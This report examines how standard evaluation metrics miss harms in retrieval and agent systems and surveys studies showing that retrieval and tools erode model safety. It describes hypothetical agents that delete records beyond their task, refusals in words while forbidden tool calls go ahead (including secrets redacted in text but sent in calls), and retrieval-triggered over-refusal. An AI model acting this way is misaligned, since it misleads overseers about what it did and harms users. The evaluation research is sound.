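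The agent suite does have the data. The developer expected two tools, search and email, and the agent called three, so Tool Correctness is 2/3, or 0.67. That passes at a threshold of 0.5 but would fail at 0.7. The formula counts calls regardless of their consequences, so an unneeded call to a calendar tool would lower the score as much as the deletion of forty records. In a task with ten calls, one wrongful deletion would leave a score of 0.9.

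Task Completion uses the full trajectory, which includes the deletion, but the task was to send a list, and the agent sent it. A judge might count the deletion as part of the outcome and lower the score, although the definition doesn't require this. When Jev is the judge, all three of its questions are about whether the agent accomplished the task.

Some other versions of the tool metric are more lenient. In *Incorrect calculation at ToolCallAccuracy*, Ragas user licux (2025) complained that an agent still scored 1 after making a tool call it didn't need, and suggested it should score 0. A collaborator on the project replied that the metric divides the matching calls by the number of expected calls. Extra calls therefore don't lower the score, and the deletion run would score 2/2. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a collection of other developers' work, lists a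 metric with the same denominator. An older DeepEval metric for multimodal systems also divided by the number of expected tools. By contrast, Google's ADK in its default mode fails any run with an unexpected call. The same deletion run could therefore score 1.0, 0.67 or 0, depending on the framework.

The most direct fix is *Tool Permission*, a metric contributed by a member of DeepEval's community. It divides the number of authorised calls by the total number of calls, whether or not the agent finished the task. If only search and email are allowed, the run scores 2/3, the same as on Tool Correctness, but it fails because Tool Permission's default pass mark is 1.0.

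Tool Permission works less well if the assistant sometimes has a good reason to delete records. The developer would then have to allow the deletion tool, and the run would score 1.0 because the metric compares only the names of tools. The developer could add DeepEval's *Argument Correctness*, in which a judge checks the values in each call against the user's request. The deletion doesn't fit the request, but the other two calls do, so the score is again 0.67 and the run passes the 0.5 threshold.

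Microsoft's Prohibited Actions evaluator avoids this averaging. It returns a pass or a fail depending on whether it detects a violation, so harmless calls can't offset the deletion. The developer still has to include such deletions in the policy.

### The job applicants

The company asks the assistant to decide which of 200 applicants to interview and to email each of them the result. Half are men and half are women, and 50 in each group are qualified. The assistant invites 60 men, including all the qualified ones, and 40 women, all of them qualified. Everyone else gets the same courteous rejection letter, which thanks them, calls their application strong and gives no reason.

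Each letter looks faultless on its own. It answers the application and gives no reason that could conflict with the retrieved job description. The assistant also did what the company asked, using the expected tools, so all three suites pass the letters.

A stricter judge for Task Completion might check whether each decision was correct. It would then fail the ten runs in which unqualified men got interviews and the ten in which qualified women didn't. Both groups would have a 90% pass rate, so a developer who compared the two rates would find no difference.

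Adding the obvious safety metric, DeepEval's *Bias*, doesn't help here. It calculates the share of opinions in an output that are free of gender, political, racial or geographical prejudice. The letter's one opinion, that the application was strong, is unbiased, so the score is 1/1. The metric is useful for detecting prejudiced wording, but it judges each output separately, and the developer can't give it a group to compare.

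Even a developer who recorded each applicant's sex and compared the two groups would need to choose the right comparison. Google Cloud's *Model bias metrics for Agent Platform* describes several ways to compare a model's results for two groups. One is accuracy difference, the share of correct decisions in one group minus the share in the other. The assistant was right about 90 of the 100 men and 90 of the 100 women, so the difference is 0, which Google Cloud says generally indicates no bias. Yet every qualified man got an interview, while only 80% of the qualified women did. To find that gap, the developer would have to compare qualified men with qualified women.

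### The distressed user

An employee asks an AI assistant nine questions about leave, expenses and pensions, and gets good answers. In the tenth message, the employee writes that everyone would be better off without them, and the assistant warmly agrees.

Conversation Completeness is 0.9 if the judge treats the tenth message as an unmet request for support, and 1.0 if the judge decides that the user wanted agreement. Both scores pass easily, because nine satisfied requests outweigh the harm in the tenth.

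More conversation metrics would hardly change the result. DeepEval's *Multi-Turn Evaluation Metrics* overstates when it says that its metrics together provide "comprehensive coverage of everything that can go wrong". Several of them measure the share of the assistant's replies that pass, so one bad reply in ten lowers the score by at most 0.1. If the judge decided that the last reply broke the assistant's role, Role Adherence would be 0.9, and Turn Relevancy would still be 1.0 because the reply was on topic.

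The same guide suggests prioritising Knowledge Retention for products that handle sensitive personal information. This metric measures whether the assistant remembers what the user said earlier. Testing for this could prevent harm like that in DeepEval's example, where an assistant recommends peanut brownies to a user with a peanut allergy. But an assistant that remembered a user's despair and agreed with it would still get a perfect score.

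The RAG suite scores one exchange at a time, so its score for the tenth message wouldn't include the nine good answers. The tenth reply would still pass, because it is relevant and, if the assistant had retrieved only the leave policy, nothing in that text would contradict it. Under Ragas's stricter rule, the reply would fail because the leave policy doesn't support it, but a kind reply would fail for the same reason. DeepEval also has a version of faithfulness for conversations, which averages the scores across the assistant's turns. If the tenth turn scored 0 and the other nine scored 1, the average would be 0.9.

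The agent suite's result is harder to predict because Task Completion depends on how the judge defines the task. If the developer records the whole session as one trajectory, the judge may well treat the task as answering questions about company policy and pass the run. The run could fail if the developer has specified that the assistant should also support staff wellbeing.

All three suites have the text of the harmful reply, so any of them could catch it with the right safety metric. Microsoft's self-harm evaluator rates a single request and response from 0 to 7 and passes anything up to 3. Content that encourages self-harm belongs at 4 or 5, so the tenth exchange should fail regardless of the other nine. The evaluator might miss a milder version in which the assistant agreed that the user was worthless but neither of them mentioned self-harm or death. DeepEval's Toxicity metric is a poor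 substitute because it measures hostility, such as insults and threats, and the reply was warm.

DeepEval also lets developers build a metric as a decision tree. The first step could check whether the assistant encouraged a distressed user and, if it did, score the conversation 0. Only conversations that passed would go on to the questions about quality, so good answers couldn't make up for a harmful one.

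### Raising the pass mark

Requiring perfect scores on the existing metrics would catch some of these harms, but not all. It would catch the deleted records, where Tool Correctness was 0.67, and the distressed user's conversation if the judge counted the unmet request for support. The salary answer would fail on relevancy, but only because it mentioned the month of the pay review. Without that sentence, it would score 1.0 on every metric. The rejection letters would still pass because they already have perfect scores.

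A higher pass mark can also discourage caution. DeepEval notes that caveats lower Answer Relevancy even when the main answer is correct. If the doctors' system gave the right dose and added a warning that the judge considered off topic, the warning would make an otherwise passing answer fail.

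## Experiments that add document retrieval to the same model

The developers of the doctors' system might skip tests for harmful content because the company that made their language model has already run many. That is reasonable only if the results still hold when the model answers from retrieved documents. Several research groups have checked this by asking the same model the same harmful questions with and without retrieval.

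### The first large test

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) ran the first large experiment of this kind. They put 5,592 harmful questions, such as how to write malware, to eleven models released in 2023 and 2024. In one version, each model answered from its own knowledge. In the other, a keyword search picked the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and the prompt told the model to use only those. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, judged the responses.

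Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe responses when given retrieved documents. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The number of risk categories in which it gave unsafe responses rose from 7 to all 16, including misinformation and adult content. A developer who tested the model only without documents would have seen no unsafe responses in nine of those categories.

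Removing every harmful Wikipedia document would have prevented less than a fifth of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer. When the model received one of the other sets, it still gave an unsafe response 7.9% of the time, and these cases made up 82% of its unsafe responses.

The researchers read a sample of these responses and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning a document about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising sources. Their experiment can't confirm this, partly because the instructions changed along with the documents.

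Three models barely changed, each for a different reason:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet was safe in both versions. Its unsafe rate was 0.3% without documents and 0.7% with safe ones, and it was also the most accurate model on harmless questions about documents.
- Zephyr was already so unsafe, at 38.5%, that documents made little difference.
- Gemma-7B looked safe because it was bad at the task. It answered only 42.5% of the harmless questions correctly and refused 22.2% of them, often because it wrongly concluded that the documents had no relevant information.

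Gemma's result shows why a team should look at a system's quality and safety scores together. A low rate of harmful answers is less reassuring if the system also fails to answer harmless questions.

An and colleagues also tested prompts that a computer search had optimised to get past Llama-3-8B's refusals. Most of the prompts that worked on the bare model failed once it could retrieve documents. Red teaming the bare model can therefore overstate the risk from this kind of attack while understating the risk from plain questions.

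### Documents that contain the answer

In that experiment, the search engine determined which documents each model received. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled this selection. They put 346 harmful questions to five small open models under four conditions: no documents, a set that included a Wikipedia article with the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, and random articles on safe subjects such as arboretums.

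The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

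A correct answer isn't always harmful, since some of the questions concern historical events. Three safety judges therefore scored the responses separately, and a response counted as unsafe if at least two flagged it. The unsafe rates were lower than the percentages in the table, but for every model they were highest with documents that contained the answer and lowest with random documents.

These results support the earlier study's main claim, that safety tests of a bare model don't carry over to a RAG system. They only partly support its claim that the safest bare model will probably also be the safest with documents. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1 were the two safest models without documents and with documents that contained the answer. Qwen was third safest without documents but became the least safe when given either documents that contained the answer or related articles. A developer who compared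 these models by their bare scores could choose poorly.

The benchmark weakens the claim that safe documents generally make models unsafe. With related articles, unsafe rates were about the same as without documents, or lower, for Gemma, Llama and Ministral. They were slightly higher for Phi and clearly higher only for Qwen. In one case, Qwen's response included a statement that the documents didn't contain the answer, then gave the answer from the model's own knowledge, which is the second pattern An and colleagues described.

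Part of the difference may come from how the two studies defined a safe document. An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two judge models both rated it unsafe, so some of their "safe" sets may have contained usable answers. Neither study shows how often a real product would retrieve a harmful answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser built their questions from articles they knew contained the answers, so their second condition occurs far more often than it would in ordinary use.

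The results also count against the theory that any long text weakens a model's safety training, because random articles made every model safer. This was partly because the models refused for lack of information. Such refusals give little assurance, since the same model might answer once it had the right document.

A trusted collection can easily contain such a document. The doctors' guidelines would probably include toxic doses. If the system gave this information to a suicidal user, the answer could still score 1.0 on both of DeepEval's starting metrics for RAG. Ministral and Qwen gave more harmful responses about suicide and self-harm when the documents contained the answer.

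### Pages that warn against harm

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) separates the effect of reading a web page from the effect of fetching it. The researchers paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages and tested eight open models. A judge scored each response from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance. The average score was 1.80 with no page, 2.47 with the page pasted into the prompt, and 2.66 when the model fetched the same page with a tool. Most of the increase therefore came from the page, and a smaller part came from fetching it.

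When the model fetched the page before receiving the harmful request, the average fell to 2.44. The researchers conclude that a model becomes less likely to refuse once it has acted on a harmful request. Tests that paste documents into the prompt may therefore understate the harm from a product that fetches documents itself.

Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised the average to 2.25. In one case, Qwen-2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one after it received a page of emergency instructions for fire wardens. With pages on unrelated subjects, the average was 1.72, slightly lower than with no page.

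Three models appear in both this study and RAG-Safety-Bench, and their results agree. The studies seem to conflict because related articles clearly increased harm for only one model in RAG-Safety-Bench. Among the shared models, pages that opposed the harmful act raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90. Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 1.76 to 1.93, which was not statistically reliable, and Gemma-3-12B's fell slightly. Four of the eight models in Nawal and colleagues' average came from the Qwen family. Scores rose by an average of about 0.7 points for those four and 0.2 for the others. Related documents do have an effect, but its size depends heavily on the model.

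### Models that decide when to search

Some products let the model decide whether to search. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared five small models without search to the same models run as agents that searched Wikipedia or the web. The agents refused fewer harmful requests and gave more stereotyped answers. GPT-4o-mini, the only commercial model, refused 96% of one set of harmful requests without search and 85% with Wikipedia. On a test of stereotyping, where 5 is the best score, its score fell from 4.28 to 3.54. None of the RAG metrics that DeepEval suggests would detect that change. But the stereotyping test doesn't show whether a product would make worse decisions about one group than another.

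Yu and colleagues claim that the loss of safety depends little on what the model retrieves. In their experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, retrieving one document reduced safety nearly as much as several rounds of searches that each returned ten, and more accurate searches made little difference. But all of these agents searched for material related to the question. The two experiments that supplied unrelated documents found no increase in harm, so the subject of the documents seems to matter much more than the number.

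The paper is also too pessimistic about safety instructions. A web agent built on Llama refused 61% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 82% for the model alone. When the researchers told the agent to consider safety before searching and to check its answer, its refusal rate rose to 82%. The same instructions made almost no difference to another agent built on Mistral. Such instructions are worth trying, but a developer would have to test them on the actual product.

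Tests that use only harmless prompts are unlikely to reveal these safety problems. On 250 harmless prompts, Llama scored 4.39 for safety without search and 4.45 with web search, a difference that was not statistically significant. Databricks and Microsoft both recommend a safety metric for RAG, but a developer who used one only on ordinary questions could get a good score for a system that answers dangerous questions.

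*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models without retrieval, with automatic retrieval, and as agents that could choose whether to search. On one set of 313 harmful instructions, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful responses to 14.3% without retrieval, 51.0% with automatic retrieval and 27.3% as an agent. Automatic retrieval usually led to the most harmful responses, probably because the model couldn't decline to search. Qwen-2.5-14B was about as safe when run as an agent as it was without retrieval, but its rate of harmful responses doubled with automatic retrieval. An agent therefore isn't always the riskier type of product, at least for this kind of harm.

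The same study provides unusually direct evidence that quality scores can miss harm. Zhan and colleagues trained the Qwen-2.5-7B agent in two ways and measured its accuracy on a set of trivia questions:

| Version of the agent | Correct trivia answers | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.5% | 27.3% |
| Trained for accuracy only | 54.9% | 36.3% |
| Trained for accuracy and safety | 54.9% | 0.2% |

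A developer who measured only accuracy would have seen no difference between the last two versions. The results also show that a model can become safer without losing quality. The simpler fixes of blocking unsafe searches or removing unsafe documents reduced the rate of harmful responses only slightly.

Training a model to search doesn't always make it less safe. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found that in ordinary use a search-trained Qwen model scored 92.5 out of 100 for refusing harmful requests, compared with 91.8 for the original. The studies used different questions, judges and measures, so they don't show how often accuracy training causes harm.

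### Harmful answers without a search

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a later paper by the same Singapore team, examines a model's decision to fetch a page. The researchers gave seven open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. When a model fetched the page, its answer was harmful 74.5% of the time on average. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the pages caused, because the researchers chose the most helpful page available for each request, and the models may have fetched pages mainly for requests they would have answered anyway.

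In the paper, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2% of them, mostly from its own knowledge. A test that counted harm only when the model used retrieval would have reported a rate of at most 7.8%. Testers therefore need to score every answer, whether or not the model used retrieval.

A written refusal is also weak evidence that the model took no action. In about a third of the cases where a model fetched a page for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. Fetching a page does little damage by itself, but the same behaviour would matter more with a tool that sends money or deletes files.

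*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) covers ten models and seven languages. When the models made no tool call, only 2.0% of their responses to harmful requests were harmful, but some of the safe responses came from models that couldn't understand the request or answer in its language. Gemma-4-31B, one of the newer models, gave harmful answers to 24.5% of the harmful requests in Igbo when it made no tool call, so a low average rate doesn't guarantee safety in every language.

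### Harms that the benchmark leaves out

RAG-Safety-Bench covers violence, sexual crimes, fraud, hate, weapons and self-harm, among other subjects, but Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out several kinds of harm that matter for RAG systems. They excluded privacy because Wikipedia is public and should contain no private information, and intellectual property because Wikipedia forbids users from uploading copyrighted material without permission. They also excluded specialised advice, such as medical and legal advice, because the category is often poorly defined and depends heavily on context.

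Those are good reasons when the documents come from Wikipedia, but a company's own collection may contain customer records and licensed publications. For the doctors' system, two of the most serious risks are revealing a patient's record and giving the wrong dose. A good result on this benchmark would be no evidence about either. Evidence about leaks of private documents has to come from other sources, including incidents in real products.

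An and colleagues included specialised advice in their tests. Two of the areas where Llama-3-8B was weakest without documents were unauthorised legal practice and tailored financial advice. But the researchers accept that answering a legal question may be fine if the product's documents are statutes, so a developer would have to decide what counts as harm for the particular product before using a general safety judge.

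Retrieved documents can also make a system too cautious. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a test that pairs harmless questions, on subjects including medicine, law and finance, with retrieved texts, some of which are harmful. The doctors' system could fail such a test by refusing to explain how to treat an overdose because a retrieved passage described how to cause one. A developer who measured only harmful answers would count that refusal as a success.

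### Disagreement among safety judges

All of these experiments rely on LLM judges, and the judges often disagree. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard scored 0.66 with each other. Google's ShieldGemma scored only 0.47 and 0.48 with the other two.

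The overall unsafe rates look similar, at 14% for Llama Guard, 17% for ShieldGemma and 20% for WildGuard, but the rates for individual subjects can differ widely. Llama Guard flagged 24.0% of the responses about cyberattacks, while ShieldGemma flagged only 4.2%. For fraud, the figures were 14.8% and 0.2%. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material but has no specific policy on fraud, so it was likely to miss fraudulent content. A developer who used only ShieldGemma would learn almost nothing about fraud from the resulting safety score.

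This makes the exact size of the increase in the 2025 experiment uncertain, because Llama Guard 2 was its only judge. The direction of the change is more certain, because later studies that used other judges also found that retrieval can make models less safe. Nawal and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers on 400 responses and found substantial agreement (kappa of 0.74).

Retrieved documents can affect the judge as well as the model under test. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), She, Peterson and colleagues gave five safety judges, including Llama Guard 2, the same questions and answers with and without harmless Wikipedia documents. Adding the documents changed 8.4% of the verdicts on answers, and even one document had an effect. The researchers checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong.

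RAG developers have to give a faithfulness judge the retrieved text. If they send the same record to a safety judge, it may miss harm it would have caught from the question and answer alone. They could run the safety judge on a sample with and without the retrieved text, and have a person review the cases where the verdicts differ.

### The lack of recent commercial models

Most of the models in these experiments are small and open, and many are now old. The commercial models in the first large test were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024. GPT-4o's unsafe rate still rose from 3.6% without retrieval to 11.4% with safe documents.

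Later evidence suggests that the effect is often smaller in commercial models. Nawal and colleagues tested six commercial models, including two versions of Gemini. Pages that opposed the harmful act raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 on the five-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose by 0.61, more than the average for the open models. *Before Retrieval Begins* also includes three commercial models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, but reports only whether they fetched the page, which they did for 21% to 44% of the harmful requests.

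These results are too old and varied to predict how much retrieval changes the safety of the best models of late 2026. Developers may know more from their own tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) evaluates a new open model on harmful requests with search and adversarial instructions.

Terms of service can also deter outside researchers from testing commercial models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested none because their questions would have broken the providers' terms and they wanted to avoid a ban. They have made the benchmark freely available for research and encourage people with internal access to commercial models to run it and publish the results.

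## Experiments that give the same model tools

Suppose a company tests its chatbot by asking for a stranger's medical file, and the chatbot refuses. Later the company gives the same model access to the records so it can work as an agent. The developers might rely on the old test because they assume the model still won't open the file.

Two benchmarks give good reason to doubt this. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) looked for runs in which a model refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same requests with and without tools.

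In an earlier study by Kumar and colleagues, a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks when people reworded the prompts, although GPT-4o refused the same requests in chat. AgentHarm, another earlier test of agents on harmful tasks, scored both refusals and completed harm but did not report how often the two occurred in the same run.

### Refusing in words while making the call

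Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models of early 2026 in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field, a model had four or five mock tools for accessing invented records. Most requests were for something forbidden, such as patient records from a drug trial, but others were for permitted data, to check for false alarms. The researchers varied the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. They collected 17,420 usable runs, of which 13,533 involved forbidden requests.

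Ordinary code checked each run's tool calls for forbidden ones and its final message for a refusal that contained none of the planted personal data. A run with both counted as a mismatch. In one example, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried clinical data and exported a document.

The table shows both rates as percentages of the runs with forbidden requests. The safety reminder told the model to check that each call was authorised and to explain a refusal instead of going ahead.

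| Model | Forbidden call, neutral instructions | Forbidden call, safety reminder | Mismatch, neutral instructions | Mismatch, safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 27 | 21 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 | 43 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 62 | 4 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 | 36 | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 | 40 | 7 | 4 |

Most forbidden calls came without a refusal. Under neutral instructions, GLM made a forbidden call in 77% of runs, but both made one and refused in only 7%. A low mismatch rate alone therefore does not show that a model is safe, since a model that never refused would score zero even if it made forbidden calls in every run.

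The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is more useful to a developer who relies on refusals. GPT-5.2 had the highest share when the instructions encouraged it to use tools freely. It refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. Claude's share under the same instructions was 7%. With the safety reminder, the highest share fell to 31%, for DeepSeek, but the six models still produced 219 mismatches, in about 5% of runs.

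Claude's good results came largely from not using tools. Under neutral instructions, it made no tool calls in 74% of these runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. When they did use a tool, each of the six models made a forbidden call at least three-quarters of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira see a weakness in their measure, because a model that never used tools would look safe. But calling no tool is often the right response to a forbidden request.

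The mismatch rate also combines cases that differ in seriousness. Tool calls come before the final message, so a model could open a file, see that it was private and decline to pass it on. Opening the file may itself break the rules, as it would for a nurse with no reason to read it, but the user learns nothing from the file. If the forbidden call exports a document, however, a later refusal can't undo the export.

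A metric that scores only the reply would pass a run in which the model's text and tool calls don't match, because the final message is a refusal without private data. Cartagena and Teixeira found a clear example in GPT-5.2's runs, where the model sometimes replaced social security numbers and passwords with "[REDACTED]" in its text while sending the real values in a tool call.

The legal runs show how refusals can give a false impression of a field. Law was the second-safest of the six fields for tool calls under neutral instructions, but it accounted for 108 of the 219 mismatches that remained with the safety reminder. The researchers think that words like "privilege" and "confidentiality" readily trigger a written refusal without stopping the model from making the call.

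### The same request with and without tools

All of those runs included tools, so they don't show what the models would have done in an ordinary chat. The earlier benchmark's published design has no chat-only version, although Gupta and colleagues write that each question was asked once in chat and once with tools. Their own benchmark does compare chat with tool use.

It contains 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three, half of them harmful. The prompts in each group share the same intent. The first is a chat message without tools, the second is a request to a model with tools, and the third is a request with tools and added pressure to comply. The results below come from the first two versions. The requests cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and 20 coded rules determine whether a tool call is unsafe. One rule forbids requests for protected health information. The researchers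 tested five open models on the 384 harmful groups.

Their main measure is conditioned divergence: of the requests that a model refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe call when it had tools. As a formula, it is

conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call ÷ all requests refused in chat.

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call on 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence was 52%. The calculation leaves out the other 95 requests because Qwen gave no refusal in chat that could carry over to tool use.

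Those 95 requests are still useful for judging whether a chat refusal predicts what the model does with tools. Qwen made 209 unsafe calls in total, so 59 came from the 95 requests it had not refused, a rate of 62%. The last column of the table gives this rate for each model, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call without a chat refusal |
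|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 47.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24.1% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14.1% |

All five models were less likely to make an unsafe tool call on requests they had refused in chat. The rate was about half as high for Llama and Gemma, but only ten percentage points lower for Qwen.

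Refusal rates were much less useful for choosing between models. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of harmful requests in chat, but Qwen's conditioned divergence was more than twice as high. A developer who compared only their chat refusals would have thought them equally safe.

Command R had the lowest divergence, at 10%, but it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with Llama's 83%. A developer who chose Command R for its low divergence might get an agent that often failed to do its job.

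Adding safety instructions reduced conditioned divergence here too. It fell from 25% with neutral instructions to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama, and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Qwen's 39% would still be far too high for an agent with access to medical records.

### Weaknesses of the two designs

Both benchmarks count the calls that models attempt, whether or not those calls would have succeeded. Gupta and colleagues did not carry out the calls, and Cartagena and Teixeira's mock tools had no logins or permission checks of their own. Counting attempts is sensible because it shows developers how much they rely on their access controls, but it overstates the harm that a well-protected product would do. For example, one type of rule in the October benchmark marks a call as unsafe if a required approval is missing, but a real bank's software would probably reject a transfer with no approval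 number.

The wording of the prompts is a more serious problem for the claim that tools cause the change. In the October benchmark, the chat prompts don't mention tools, while the tool prompts tell the model to use particular ones, so the wording changes along with the access to tools. Gupta and colleagues admit that they can't separate the two effects, but they also call the failure "intrinsic to the tool call setting", which their design can't establish. A fourth version of each request, with the chat wording and the tools switched on, would have helped separate them.

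The earlier benchmark partly fills this gap. Half of its prompts named the tools and half described only the goal. The two kinds of prompt produced a statistically clear difference only for GPT-5.2, whose overall rate of forbidden calls changed by ten percentage points. Naming a tool is therefore unlikely to explain all of the unsafe calls. But the two studies tested different models, so naming the tools could still explain much of Qwen's 52%.

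Some of the October rules check tool calls for keywords, including "bypass", "evade" and "contraindicated". Such a rule would mark a search as unsafe if a pharmacist's agent looked up contraindicated drugs to avoid them, and it would miss a harmful search that used none of the keywords. The full set of rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs with harmless requests, depending on the model, which is reassuring as long as those requests resemble the ones a real product receives.

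In most fields, Cartagena and Teixeira used a blunter rule that forbade any call to a tool described as opening sensitive data. All their rules together flagged 3.8% of all runs with permitted requests, but 14.2% of DeepSeek's. The researchers count these as false alarms, though at least one looks like a real problem. DeepSeek was asked to check a single setting, found the answer, and then fetched the entire configuration, including secrets. A developer would want to know about that call, but the request was harmless, so a test made up only of harmful requests would have missed it.

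The agents in both studies were also very simple. The October benchmark's agents had no memory or planning and were scored on a single response. The earlier study's agents could take up to ten steps but received only one user message. Five of the seven forbidden requests in each field used known tricks for getting past refusals, so the rates don't estimate what ordinary users would experience. Newer models may also behave differently. The benchmarks are better evidence that a chat test can miss unsafe actions than of how often deployed agents take them, and they don't show whether companies test those agents with their tools attached.

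### Whether text tests predict discrimination

Refusal tests don't help detect discrimination, because screening job applicants is a legitimate task. Developers might instead rely on a bias test that scores a model's text, such as one that checks for stereotypes, and hope it predicts how the model will treat people when it acts as an agent.

There is very little evidence on whether a model's results on text benchmarks match its behavior when it has tools. A direct test would score several models on a text benchmark, have each one screen applicants, approve loans or buy things with working tools, and compare the two sets of results. None of the experiments below included all of these steps.

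*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) came closest to testing whether a model's results on a text test predict its decisions. In the text test, eight models judged a person's likely university and school from a Chilean surname alone, dividing 100 points between higher-status and lower-status outcomes. The same models then scored fictional applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, using matched applications that differed only in the name.

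Gemini 3.6 Flash rated surnames associated with the elite 62 points higher for high status than common surnames, but it scored the two groups' applications almost the same. A developer who relied on the text test would have worried most about this model. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was only 0.20, which could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.63).

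This result is limited because eight models are too few to measure a correlation precisely, and most of them showed almost no effect on decisions, which left little for the text test to predict. A similar test might work better on models that discriminate more. Another limit is that the models gave their decisions as scores, without using tools.

*Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared standard bias tests with more realistic writing tasks. The standard tests were no better than chance at identifying which model would be least biased when writing longer, realistic texts. Results for one realistic use also poorly predicted results for another, so even a good bias test for one product may not work for a different one.

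### Hiring, lending and medical triage

Several recent experiments measured models' decisions by changing only the name on an application. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictional candidates and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-associated names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-associated names, and nine favoured Black-associated names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

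Gender gaps also appeared in newer models. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), five of seven favoured women in hiring decisions. Models often left demographic factors out of their written reasoning, so testers couldn't rely on it to find such a gap.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference, though they could not rule out small gaps in the lending and triage rankings. In the test most relevant to agents, they had the models submit some decisions through function calls, the format agents use for tools. The gap between groups in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points with text answers and 1.5 with function calls, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

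That is some evidence that the format of a decision matters little, but it is weak evidence about agents, because the function only submitted a verdict. An agent screening applicants would also choose what to look up about each person, whom to contact and when to stop searching. Any of those steps could introduce unequal treatment.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tried to measure the effect of more agent-like behaviour. They asked four models to decide directly, to reason first, to simulate a panel discussion, or to say whether they needed more information. Four of 34 combinations of model, field and prompt showed a consistent difference between groups, all in hiring. In those four, names associated with White men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The differences did not grow steadily as the prompts became more agent-like.

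The paper is subtitled *Do LLM Agents Discriminate When They Act?*, but its agents take no actions. Each decision is a single response, and a model that asks for more information never receives any. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment is also too small to rule out modest effects.

The paper's most useful finding for developers may be a mistake in an earlier draft. That draft compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, and found a ratio of about 2.4. But six random scores are more likely to include an extreme value than two, so the expected ratio is already 2.25 when scores are normally distributed and there is no discrimination. If repeated runs on one application differ by 4 points on average, a developer should expect a gap of about 9 points between six groups from noise alone.

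### Agents that play a character

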